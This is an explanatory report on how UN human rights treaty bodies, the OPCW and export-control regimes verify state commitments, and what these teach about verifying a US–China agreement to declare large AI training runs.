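# Lessons from Treaty Monitoring Bodies for Verifying Commitments on Advanced AI

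## What verification means and how the three systems are built

Treaty monitoring means checking whether states do what they promised in an international agreement. International bodies have monitored very different kinds of promises for decades. United Nations committees read states' reports on torture, racial discrimination and other human rights matters. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants and the sites of suspected attacks. Four groups of exporting countries agree which goods need a licence and tell one another about worrying buyers. Advanced artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large AI training runs in advance. Each side would need a way to tell whether the other was running one in secret.

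An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust step by step until the model predicts its data well. This process is called a training run. Developers carry it out on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once, and they link thousands of these chips in data centres. Compute is the computing power used, often counted in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, that keeps 10,000 chips busy for about two and a half weeks. Daley points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, which makes compute a natural thing to monitor. Observers outside the building can learn much less about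 what the chips are doing.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping its commitments. Photographing a missile base from a satellite is monitoring, and concluding that the base holds more missiles than the treaty allows is verification. Enforcement comes afterwards, when other states decide what to do about a breach. They may protest, withhold the benefits of membership, impose sanctions or, rarely, use force. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) separates monitoring from enforcement because those who can collect information often cannot use it to change a state's behaviour.

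Judging compliance is partly political, even when the data are good. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes how analysts sort the data, compare sources and try to clear up ambiguities. Political leaders then decide whether the findings amount to a violation, and whether the violation matters. Some uncertainty remains after any amount of analysis. Better sensors can reduce it, but they don't help when the treaty's wording leaves unclear whether an activity is allowed.

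A finding of breach also does not guarantee a response. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) is the standard handbook in the field, by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre on verification. It reports that in 1993 the United States used satellite images to support its allegation before the UN Security Council that North Korea was breaking its nuclear commitments, and that the Council did not act.

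### Five tests of a verification system

A failed negotiation shows what a verification system has to do well. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

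Commitments differ in whether outsiders can detect a violation. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a distant seismograph can pick it up. But when a state that has promised never to use a stored weapon changes its mind, nothing looks different from outside.

The likelihood of detection also matters, but it need not be close to certain. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that even low levels of verification can deter cheating, because cheaters never know how long they will go undetected. Suppose each year's checks have a one-in-five chance of exposing a hidden programme. Over five years the chance rises to about two in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67) if each year's checks are independent of the last, which they often are not. If the programme is in a building that inspectors never enter, repeating the same checks does not improve the chance of finding it.

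Detection must also be timely. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has called treaties "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. Building a missile force takes years, but the training run sketched above takes less than three weeks, and even one that lasts several months leaves little time for a slow diplomatic inquiry.

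One measure of a verification system is how often it accuses parties that are complying. Seismologists in 1963 could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a nervous government might have mistaken earthquakes for cheating. When violations are rare, most of the sites a check flags can be compliant, even if the check is fairly accurate. Suppose two of 1,000 sites are in breach, and a check catches 90% of breaches but also flags 1% of compliant sites. It will flag about twelve sites, and ten of those will be compliant. UNIDIR and VERTIC therefore want a compliance process that can separate genuine allegations from those that rest on ambiguous information or serve political ends.

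The last test is what secrets the process exposes. An inspector who comes to look at one thing also sees others, and in 1963 inspections offered opportunities for spying as well as assurance. No compromise saved the comprehensive test ban, and the treaty that the two powers signed later that year left out underground tests, which could not be policed from a distance. Treaty negotiators have since developed managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected party hide secrets while still showing inspectors what they need to see. For example, the host may cover equipment or switch off certain computers.

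### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the US Congress monitors government agencies, distinguishes two ways to organise the search for violations. In a police patrol, a central authority searches on its own initiative, through audits, hearings or inspections. In a fire alarm system, the authority gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and waits for them to do so. Fire alarms take less work for the authority because the people with a grievance do the searching.

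Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, applied the distinction to treaties. He classed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out, as a police patrol. His example of a fire alarm was the environmental agreement that accompanied the North American Free Trade Agreement. It allowed any resident or private group in Canada, Mexico or the United States to allege that one of the three governments was failing to enforce its own environmental law. Between 1995 and the time of his article, the agreement's secretariat received forty-three submissions and completed nine factual records. The three environment ministers voted on whether to open each record and again on whether to publish it, so the accused government took part in both decisions.

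Raustiala notes that a treaty that relies only on states' reports about themselves has neither a patrol, in which a monitoring body looks for violations, nor an alarm, which lets private parties report them. Many treaties work this way. States have reasons to prefer it, one being that private complaints start processes that governments find hard to control.

In Dai's more general account, the form of monitoring depends on whether victims can easily detect a violation and whether their own government wants to protect them. Prisoners know when guards beat them, but the government that would have to welcome their evidence is the one they accuse. A hidden stock of chemical weapons has no victims until someone uses it, so complaints would come too late. An undeclared training run seems more like the stockpile. Some employees would know of it, but outsiders might feel no harm until the finished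 model was in use. Dai acknowledges that the comparison with Congress has a limit. Congress creates agencies and delegates power to them, while international institutions have much less leverage over the states that set them up.

### The transparency–security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals do not agree to monitoring more often if it can expose cheating. Military spending took about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016, and two states that expect to match each other's weapons could both save money by agreeing not to build them. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove that fear by accepting monitoring, but holds back because of everything else the other side would see.

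Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring a new weapon. If it tries, the monitor notices with probability τ. Let S be the value that a deal creates for the two sides together, compared with having no deal. Let G be what the arming state gains if it gets the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and let δ (a number below one) discount future gains. In simplified notation, a deal can keep the arming state honest if

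δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheating state stands to lose. The bracket gives the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because the monitor catches the attempt first. The right side is what the state expects to gain, minus the cost of trying. A given temptation to cheat therefore requires a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This minimum rises with how quickly a state could arm in secret and how much it would gain.

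There is also a maximum level of openness. Access that reveals cheating may also reveal targets, weak points or the loyalty of the army, and so improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict. Above the maximum, the monitor would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If openness reveals nothing of military use, there is no maximum, and in the model a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

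The gap between minimum and maximum depends on what the parties limit and on who is inspected. Plants that produce fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that could be done at many military bases, so verifying a ban on it would require far more intrusive inspections. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, makes verification harder because a breach can look like ordinary civilian activity. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that states do not want to give up its civilian benefits for arms control.

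Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor with its own means, and agreements with inspections came in the rare cases where both sides judged the risk to their secrets to be mild. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The evidence for this motive is less clear because Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

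Other scholars attribute the scarcity of agreements to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because the other side refuses the inspections that would reassure them. The three periods they study cover about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem affected very large arms races, but this figure does not measure the share of failed negotiations that the trade-off explains. Their model also omits false accusations, because its monitor can miss cheating but never detects cheating that did not happen. This is a serious omission for a test ban policed by seismograph or an AI agreement policed by inference from power use.

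The trade-off is not always severe. UNIDIR and VERTIC reported in 2003 that the chemical industry's early fears about losing commercial secrets to inspectors had not come true. Daley expects more trouble with AI, because AI tools that help a monitor detect violations in the data it receives will also help it infer things it was never meant to learn.

### How many agreements have any oversight

At a two-day research event at Uppsala University in Sweden in April 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, as described in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. At the highest level, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states say. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group,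 nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, had no oversight of any kind. These figures count agreements, so they don't show how many weapons go unmonitored.

Some of these agreements may be less neglected than they look. The interwar naval limits worked because foreign intelligence could check them, and a count of treaty provisions would miss that. The decline in new agreements with independent verification is harder to explain this way. Wan and colleagues found 17 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a moment of shared vulnerability. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, sufficient monitoring makes trust unnecessary. Wan and colleagues themselves remark that the most durable systems arose between adversaries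 who had no other way to know whether the other side was cheating.

### Three systems compared

The UN counts nine core human rights treaties (Creamer and Simmons, 2019, *The Proof Is in the Process*), and a committee of experts reviews states under each one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a single organisation with its own inspectors. Export controls have no central treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. It succeeded COCOM, a Cold War body of 17 states that restricted sales to communist countries.

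| | UN human rights treaty bodies | OPCW | Export-control regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | First committee began work in 1970 | 1997 | Nuclear Suppliers Group 1974; Australia Group 1985; Missile Technology Control Regime 1987; Wassenaar Arrangement 1995 |
| Membership | States join each treaty separately, from about 60 parties to 196 | 193 states | Nuclear Suppliers Group 48; Australia Group 42 and the European Union; Missile Technology Control Regime 35; Wassenaar Arrangement 42 |
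| Legal force | Binding treaties; committee findings are recommendations | Binding treaty with compulsory declarations and inspections | Political commitments that members carry out through national law |
| Who collects evidence | The state under review, with additions from non-governmental groups | States declare; OPCW inspectors check | National licensing, customs and intelligence services |
| Who judges | Independent experts | The Executive Council, made up of member states, and the conference of all parties | Each government for itself |

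The three systems differ in which parts are independent of governments. Members of human rights committees are independent, but they rely heavily on evidence from the state they are judging. The OPCW has independent inspectors, but governments decide what to do with their findings, and any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of another. In the export-control regimes, national governments both hold the evidence and judge compliance. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes one such regime as a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance. A member that licenses a sale its partners would have refused may face their complaints, but not an inspection.

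## How human rights committees test what states report

A human rights committee begins with a report that the government under review has written about itself. When governments negotiated the racial discrimination convention in 1965, Sweden, the Netherlands and France were among those that considered such reports meaningless unless individuals could also complain, according to Creamer and Simmons. The final text made reports compulsory and complaints optional, and later treaties mostly did the same. The committees have since gained other ways to check these reports, though several require the government's consent.

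### One review from start to finish

The Committee against Torture consists of ten independent experts, who are elected by the states parties and receive no salary. A state must submit its first report within a year of joining the Convention against Torture, and another every four years. Angola joined in 2019. Its first report arrived on 22 August 2024, according to a status list from the United Nations (2025). *ONU revisará a cuatro países por cumplimiento contra la tortura* (2026), from the news site Sociedad Noticias, lists Angola for review at the session of 16 November to 4 December 2026, along with Belize, Moldova and Norway. Angola's first examination was therefore scheduled for seven years after it joined, when its report would be more than two years old.

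Under the older procedure, the state files a report, the committee sends a list of issues, the state replies in writing, and the two sides meet. Under the simplified procedure, the committee starts by sending its questions, called a list of issues prior to reporting, and the state's answers are its report. For a torture review, the committee might ask how many complaints of police violence prosecutors received, how many they took to court and what sentences the judges passed. A government that chooses its own topics can leave out such figures without drawing attention to the gap, but if the committee has asked for them, any reader can see that they are missing.

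The committees disagree about how well this procedure works, according to an automatic transcript of their chairs' June 2026 meeting (United Nations, *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, 2026). A member of the torture committee, which introduced the procedure, said it had made the exchange with governments more focused and more technical. A member of the racial discrimination committee replied that the last set of recommendations already tells a state what to cover and when, so a new list of questions adds work without any benefit. He also pointed out that the procedure was supposed to bring in more reports. The number of reports has instead dropped severely since 2019, according to the secretariat's figures, but those figures don't measure whether the reports that do arrive are better.

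The drawback is that someone has to research the country before the state writes anything. UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026) summarises a meeting where a UN official explained that this research depends on staff the committees may not have.

The next step is a public dialogue. The government sends a delegation, usually to Geneva, and the torture committee normally questions it in two three-hour meetings on consecutive days, which the UN broadcasts online. Members have already heard from non-governmental organisations in private. The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT, 2026) counted 25 groups at such briefings before the reviews of Gabon, Italy, Pakistan and Tajikistan in April and May 2026. The committee cannot summon witnesses or demand files, so it can only ask a minister or an ambassador to explain publicly why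 the official account differs from what others have told it.

The committee then publishes its concluding observations, which note improvements, set out concerns and make recommendations. A small group of part-time experts does this work quickly. In a three-week session in February 2026, the women's rights committee planned to adopt concluding observations on eight states, nine lists of issues prior to reporting and ten follow-up assessments, according to the UN human rights office's programme (OHCHR, 2026).

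Committees follow up only on their most urgent recommendations. The economic and social rights committee picks three and gives the state 24 months to reply. The torture committee allows about a year. It reviewed Israel in November 2025, and OMCT's *Israel CAT warns of systematic torture and ill treatment of Palestinians* gives 28 November 2026 as the deadline for Israel's reply. The committee then grades what the state has done on each recommendation. An A means that the state has largely implemented it, a B1 that it has taken substantive steps, and a B2 that it has taken initial ones. A C means that the state did nothing or that what it did failed to address the problem, and a D means that the reply contained too little information to judge.

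No state received an A in two recent rounds of follow-up grading by the Committee against Torture. In November 2025, the committee's follow-up rapporteur reported grades for 18 recommendations: six B1, four B2, four C and four D (UN Geneva, 2025). The next round was worse, with five grades of B2 and eight of C, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations and Reprisals* from April 2026. The committee also invites states to send a plan for their remaining recommendations, but none of the replies in that period included one.

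The D grade is sensible because it stops a vague answer from passing as partial progress. But states that send nothing get no grade, so a government that stays silent avoids the public C it would get for honestly reporting that it had done nothing. In April 2026, another 22 states had let their deadlines pass without sending anything, and the committee could only read out their names and send reminders.

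### Evidence from outside the government

Domestic regulators often encourage honest self-reporting by being lenient with those who confess. Creamer and Simmons cite the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has closed many cases without sanctions after companies reported their own violations. A human rights committee cannot make this offer, because it has no penalty to waive. AI developers' reports about their own models raise the same problem. The committee relies on other people to contradict the state, and some ways of doing so require more agreement from the state than others.

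| Source | What it supplies | Whether the state must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow reports | A rival account from non-governmental groups | No |
| National human rights institutions | An account from a public body with legal independence | The state has to create and fund the institution |
| Individual complaints | A ruling on what happened to one person | Yes, through a separate declaration or protocol |
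| Confidential inquiries under the torture convention | A finding on whether torture is systematic | States can opt out when they join; a visit needs further agreement |
| Reviews without a report | Public findings on a state that has not filed | No |
| Visits by the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | First-hand inspection of places of detention | Yes, once, by joining the Optional Protocol |

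Committees test what states report mainly against shadow reports from non-governmental groups, which usually file them a few weeks or months before the committee takes up a country. For example, the child rights committee set a deadline of 1 August for its preparatory meeting on Belize, China and South Sudan at the end of September 2026, according to Child Rights Connect, a network that helps such groups take part. These groups often have an agenda, and a committee in Geneva can't go and check what they say. In February 2026, one government representative complained to the economic and social rights committee that its experts should use verified information. Committees deal with this problem by putting the allegation to the government's delegation in public and seeing whether it can produce better evidence. This works well when the government holds figures that would settle the matter, but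 badly when the dispute is over a single incident, such as a beating in a police cell.

A national human rights institution has a role between the government and these groups. The Scottish Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Reporting and Monitoring Calendar* (2025) describes this role as a bridge to the international system. The commission contributes to treaty reviews of the United Kingdom and helps local groups with their own submissions. Its status as a public body gives its evidence weight, but may also allow a hostile government to weaken the commission by changing its budget or leadership.

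Individual complaints give the committees a much more detailed view of the facts. A person who has tried the available remedies at home sends the committee a case file, the state responds, and the committee decides whether the state breached the treaty. Of the 175 parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, 116 accept this procedure, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). Only 31 of the 173 parties to the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights accept complaints.

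In the two sessions up to March 2026, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the first covenant, decided 72 complaints on their merits and found a violation in 71. The committee also declared 16 complaints inadmissible and discontinued 43, and an unknown number were never registered, so the rulings do not show that nearly every complaint is true. They are an even weaker guide to which countries are worst, since a victim needs to have heard of the procedure and usually needs a lawyer willing to take on the government.

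The torture convention's committee can appoint some of its members to make a confidential inquiry if it receives reliable information with well-founded indications that a state practises torture systematically. They may visit only if the state agrees, but a state cannot prevent a finding by refusing. In 1996 and again in 2017, the committee concluded without a visit that torture was systematic in Egypt, relying on information from non-governmental groups and other UN bodies. The committee sends its findings to the government and, after consulting it, may publish a summary.

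A committee can also review a state that has sent no report. Otherwise, a government could avoid scrutiny by not reporting, and the prospect of being reviewed without giving its own account gives it a reason to file. But the secretariat told the committee chairs in June 2026 that only one such review had taken place during 2024 and 2025. Hundreds of submitted reports are awaiting review, and time spent on a state that has not reported delays them further.

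Only the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture regularly carries out its own inspections. Its members can enter any place of detention in a state that has joined the Optional Protocol to the torture convention, and can interview prisoners in private. The state may object to a visit only on narrow and urgent grounds, such as serious disorder there. In exchange, the subcommittee keeps its report confidential unless the state agrees to publish it or refuses to cooperate. Confidentiality makes it easier for governments to let inspectors in, but it also keeps the system's best evidence out of the public debate that the other tools are meant to start.

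Governments can still refuse entry despite this right. In October 2022 the subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia after two state governments kept it out of some facilities, and it later abandoned the visit. Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), a joint statement by several organisations, notes that the subcommittee made only four visits in 2025. Ninety-six states have joined the protocol, as Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* reports, so at that pace the subcommittee would need 24 years to visit each one once. The protocol also obliges every member to set up a national body for visiting prisons, and these bodies have to do most of the inspecting.

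### How many states report

At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had never filed a first report, and 37 more were behind schedule. In its 2024 annual report, the United Nations committee counted 28 states with an overdue first report and 49 with a later one overdue. The convention had about 174 parties by then, so the share with overdue reports had risen from 38 to about 44 per cent, if the two counts follow the same rules. Equatorial Guinea's first report has been overdue since November 2003, and Eswatini's since April 2005.

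At the end of 2023, the date of the latest count across all the committees, 143 of 197 states had 483 overdue reports between them, according to ISHR (2024), the International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders. This share, 73 per cent, is much higher than the share for the torture treaty alone because most states have joined several treaties and are counted if they are late under any one of them. In February 2026, the economic and social rights committee was waiting for 49 reports, including 21 first reports.

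Even if few reports were overdue, a committee's information could be out of date. According to a United Nations list, Uganda's eleventh to nineteenth reports on racial discrimination were due in 2005, and it submitted them as one document in 2025. That filing removed nine reports from the list of overdue reports, but the committee had gone two decades without the information they should have provided.

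A missing report does not reliably show that a state is hiding abuses. In August 2025, the states that had not submitted a first report to the Committee against Torture included Eritrea, which has one of the world's most closed governments, but also the Bahamas and Fiji. Many governments miss reports only because they are short of staff. A small foreign ministry may owe reports to eight committees and have two people to write them.

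### Whether reporting reduces abuse

Simmons and Creamer (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, found that taking part in the torture convention's reporting process was associated with less pervasive torture, although scholars had long assumed that self-reporting achieved little. They compared original data on the reports states had submitted to the convention's committee with how widespread torture and inhuman treatment were in each country. They also looked for a connection within these countries, and presented evidence of groups writing shadow reports, press attention and legislative activity on torture. Their theory is that reports matter mainly because of the information they give people at home.

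This result is difficult to convert into a number of people spared torture. Researchers generally score torture on coarse scales, using what outside observers publish each year, and a country can change a good deal without its score changing. The direction of the association is therefore better established than the number of people it represents.

*The Proof Is in the Process*, by Creamer and Simmons, extends the inquiry to several treaties and documents four mechanisms through which reporting might bring about improvement. The first is elite socialisation, in which officials who repeatedly prepare reports and defend them before experts may come to accept the standards they discuss. The second is learning and capacity building, since a ministry that must state how many detainees died in custody has to start counting them. The third is domestic mobilisation, which the torture study emphasised,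 in which campaigners, journalists and legislators use the review to press the government. The fourth is law development, in which recommendations and general comments, including some on digital technology, clarify what a treaty requires so that judges and lawmakers can apply it.

These mechanisms need different conditions. A ministry can learn to count deaths in custody even in a country with no free press, as long as someone senior wants the figure. Mobilisation needs people who can read the findings and use them to put pressure on the government.

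In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015), Creamer and Simmons scored reports to the torture committee and also found that democracies, especially new ones, tended to write better reports. The governments whose prisons most need outside attention are therefore likely to supply the poorest information about them. Among the states that filed reports, quality had improved over time.

The best-known evidence on the other side is an older study, Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), which covered 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, fair trials and genocide. States that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not, but once Hathaway controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected. She suggested that joining a treaty is an easy way for a government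 to express a commitment, and that this can relieve the pressure on it to change. Hafner-Burton, in *Making Human Rights a Reality* (2013), also doubts that treaties with such weak enforcement have achieved much.

Critics found two problems with Hathaway's result. Goodman and Jinks (2003), in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*, argued that a country which opens up may appear to get worse, because victims and reporters can describe abuses that used to stay hidden. Fariss (2018), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argued that the people who compile the yearly reports have come to look harder and count more acts as abuse, so the same score reflects better conduct today than in the 1980s. When Fariss corrected for this, the relationship between ratifying treaties and respecting rights turned positive. The correction depends on a statistical model of how standards have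 shifted, and other scholars dispute the size of that shift.

Hathaway compared states inside a treaty with states outside it, while Simmons and Creamer studied what happened as states took part in reporting and review. Both findings could be right if signing a treaty has little effect by itself and the questioning that follows has more.

Selection bias is the hardest problem for all of these studies, because governments choose whether to join a treaty and whether to report. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely than other dictatorships both to practise torture and to join the torture convention, which can make the treaty look harmful. Selection probably makes reporting look more helpful than it is, because governments that already plan to reform have less to hide.

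States that report could improve at almost twice the rate of those that don't, even if reporting had no effect, because states that intend to reform may be more likely to report. Suppose that 50 of 100 states intend to reform. Of these, 40 file reports, and half improve whether or not they file. Of the other 50 states, 20 file, and one in ten improves whether or not it files. Then 22 of the 60 states that filed improve, or 37 per cent, compared with 8 of the 40 that did not file, or 20 per cent.

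Selection could therefore explain the whole association in principle. Researchers can adjust for democracy, income or war, but they can't measure a minister's private intention to reform. The evidence of mobilisation makes a purely statistical explanation less likely. If press coverage and parliamentary activity follow a review, and the committee set the review's date by its own calendar, the review probably contributed to them. Even so, a debate in parliament does not show that anyone stopped beating prisoners. The evidence seems to justify only the conclusion that reporting probably helps in countries where people can act on it, by an unknown amount.

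A UN funding shortage has since made a better test possible. In 2025 it forced the torture committee to cancel a session, which postponed six country reviews for reasons unrelated to how those states behaved. Across all the committees, 39 reviews were postponed that year. Comparing those countries with others whose reviews went ahead would largely avoid the selection problem, although 39 is a small sample.

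### The funding crisis of 2025 and 2026

The committees depend on the UN's regular budget, to which the states they review contribute. Many states pay late, some pay only part of what they owe, and the UN has no cash reserve to cover the gap. One of the chairs observed in June 2026 that two countries are responsible for 42 per cent of the budget, so a delay by either can stop all the committees from meeting.

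The secretariat told the chairs that 40 per cent of meetings in 2025 had been cancelled, with cuts of 43 per cent for 2026. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026), a compilation of official statements, puts the loss in 2025 at 30 per cent of meeting time, or 28 weeks. The 2025 figures probably differ because they start from different baselines. The compilation also reports that "sessions" fell from 145 in 2024 to 103 in 2025. These must be state reviews, because the committees never hold that many sessions. The committees expected to finish about 86 reviews in 2026.

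For the first time, the torture committee lost a session for lack of money, so it could not consider 30 individual complaints as planned. The Human Rights Committee lost its autumn session. In early 2026 the disability committee announced that it could not meet in March because the UN had not funded sign-language interpretation and captioning, and the money came only after public protest. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture normally makes eight or nine visits a year. It made four in 2025 and three in 2026 by June, and hoped to make two more. The subcommittee cannot replace prison visits with online meetings, as a committee can when it discusses a late report.

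By January 2026, 332 state reports were waiting for review. Two committees would need five years to clear their backlogs even if no new reports arrived. The average wait across the committees had almost doubled from about two years in 2023. The secretariat calculated that if every state filed on time, the committees would take about 18 years on average to review them all with their current meeting time, rather than the eight years set by the review cycle the chairs have agreed on.

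The funding rules make this worse. The UN General Assembly allots each committee meeting time based on the number of reports it received over the previous four years, at a rate of two and a half reports a week. When fewer reports arrive, the committee gets less time, the queue moves more slowly, and governments have less reason to write a report that nobody will read for years. The simplified procedure was meant to help, but two committees have cut back on it. The racial discrimination committee now offers it only to states with long-overdue reports, and states that filed on time feel penalised. The economic and social rights committee has stopped offering it. Its chair said the members had been ready to go ahead until they learned there was no money.

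Outside groups have lost access too. ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by organisations including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, reports that 65 groups briefed the torture committee in 2025, compared with 111 in 2023. Much of this drop follows from the cancelled session. The committee met three times in 2023 and twice in 2025, so the average fell from 37 groups a session to about 33. Fewer sessions explain less of the fall at the Human Rights Committee, where participation went from 220 people in 2024 to 94 in 2025, or from about 73 a session to 47. Groups have been unable to brief the committees online during formal sessions since January 2024, and dates are confirmed so late that those who need a visa have little chance of getting one in time.

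These cuts have weakened the outside scrutiny that gives self-reporting its value. A government's delegation can still join a dialogue by video, but the people who might contradict it generally have to travel to Geneva.

### Informing critics at home

The committees are good at giving domestic critics material they can cite. A campaigner may have said for years that the police hold suspects too long without a lawyer. After a review, the campaigner can cite a published finding by independent experts, a minister's answer on camera, and a deadline for action. The committee has added little to what the country knew about its police, but it has made the official position harder to maintain.

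Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties have their greatest effect in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies gain less from a committee in Geneva because they already have courts and elections, while people in stable autocracies may badly want its help but have no safe way to use it. Employees who disclose what an AI company is doing would also need a safe way to do so.

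Governments can cut off this source of evidence with few consequences. In 2016, four Burundian lawyers took part in the torture committee's review of a special report it had demanded from their government. Soon afterwards, the public prosecutor asked for their disbarment and the seizure of their property, and a court eventually agreed. The lawyers complained to the committee, but Burundi refused to take part in the procedure. On 23 December 2025, more than nine years after the review, the committee announced that Burundi had broken the convention by retaliating against the lawyers. It urged Burundi to restore their licences and provide redress. In April 2026, Burundi was one of the 22 states that had not sent the committee their follow-up information.

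## Chemical industry declarations and routine inspections

The OPCW can send inspectors to check a government's report, whereas a human rights committee that doubts one has to hope that somebody else will contradict it. But inspecting a factory may settle very little, because chemical weapons and ordinary goods share ingredients and equipment. Ink makers, for example, use thiodiglycol, which is one reaction away from mustard gas. Factories now make foam and hard plastics from phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War.

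The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to why someone holds them. Inspectors cannot see a purpose, so the negotiators gave them things to count. Governments declare which sites make or use certain chemicals, and in what quantities, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find at the sites. The agreement on AI training runs that Daley considers would use amounts of compute much as this treaty uses tonnes of chemicals.

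### Schedules and tonnage thresholds

The treaty lists chemicals in schedules, and the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, sets out the criteria for each. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could help make weapons but have some legitimate uses, and that companies do not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals could also help make weapons, but industry produces them in bulk.

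A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make discrete organic chemicals (roughly, separate carbon compounds, as opposed to polymers) that are not on any of the treaty's lists. The treaty includes these plants because equipment that makes pesticides or drug ingredients could also make chemical weapons. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold, since nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements.

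The inspection thresholds below come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UK National Authority (UKNA) for firms expecting a visit. The declaration thresholds are in the treaty's Verification Annex.

| Category | Example | Yearly amount above which a state declares the site | Yearly amount above which inspectors can visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Any production, except small laboratory amounts for research or medicine | Any declared production facility |
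| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Pesticide and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Thresholds keep the system affordable, but they leave gaps. The OPCW (2025) reported that states had 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were large enough for inspection. Half of the Schedule 2 sites fell below the inspection threshold. Schedule 3 rules count only production, so a firm that buys 1,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and uses it all does not have to declare its plant under the treaty.

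### What national authorities do

Because the OPCW deals with governments, each government needs an office to deal with companies. The treaty calls this office a national authority. Britain's collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. It forwards the declarations to The Hague and escorts visiting inspectors. Anyone who wants to make or hold the most toxic chemicals needs a licence.

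As in human rights reporting, the party under inspection supplies the initial information. But a British company that keeps inadequate records or shuts inspectors out can face prosecution, whereas a human rights committee cannot threaten a ministry with anything comparable. Prosecution is possible only where a government has passed the necessary law. The OPCW found that, of the 24 members of the UN conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, 14 had comprehensive legislation in 2025, five had partial legislation and five had none, including two that had not joined the treaty.

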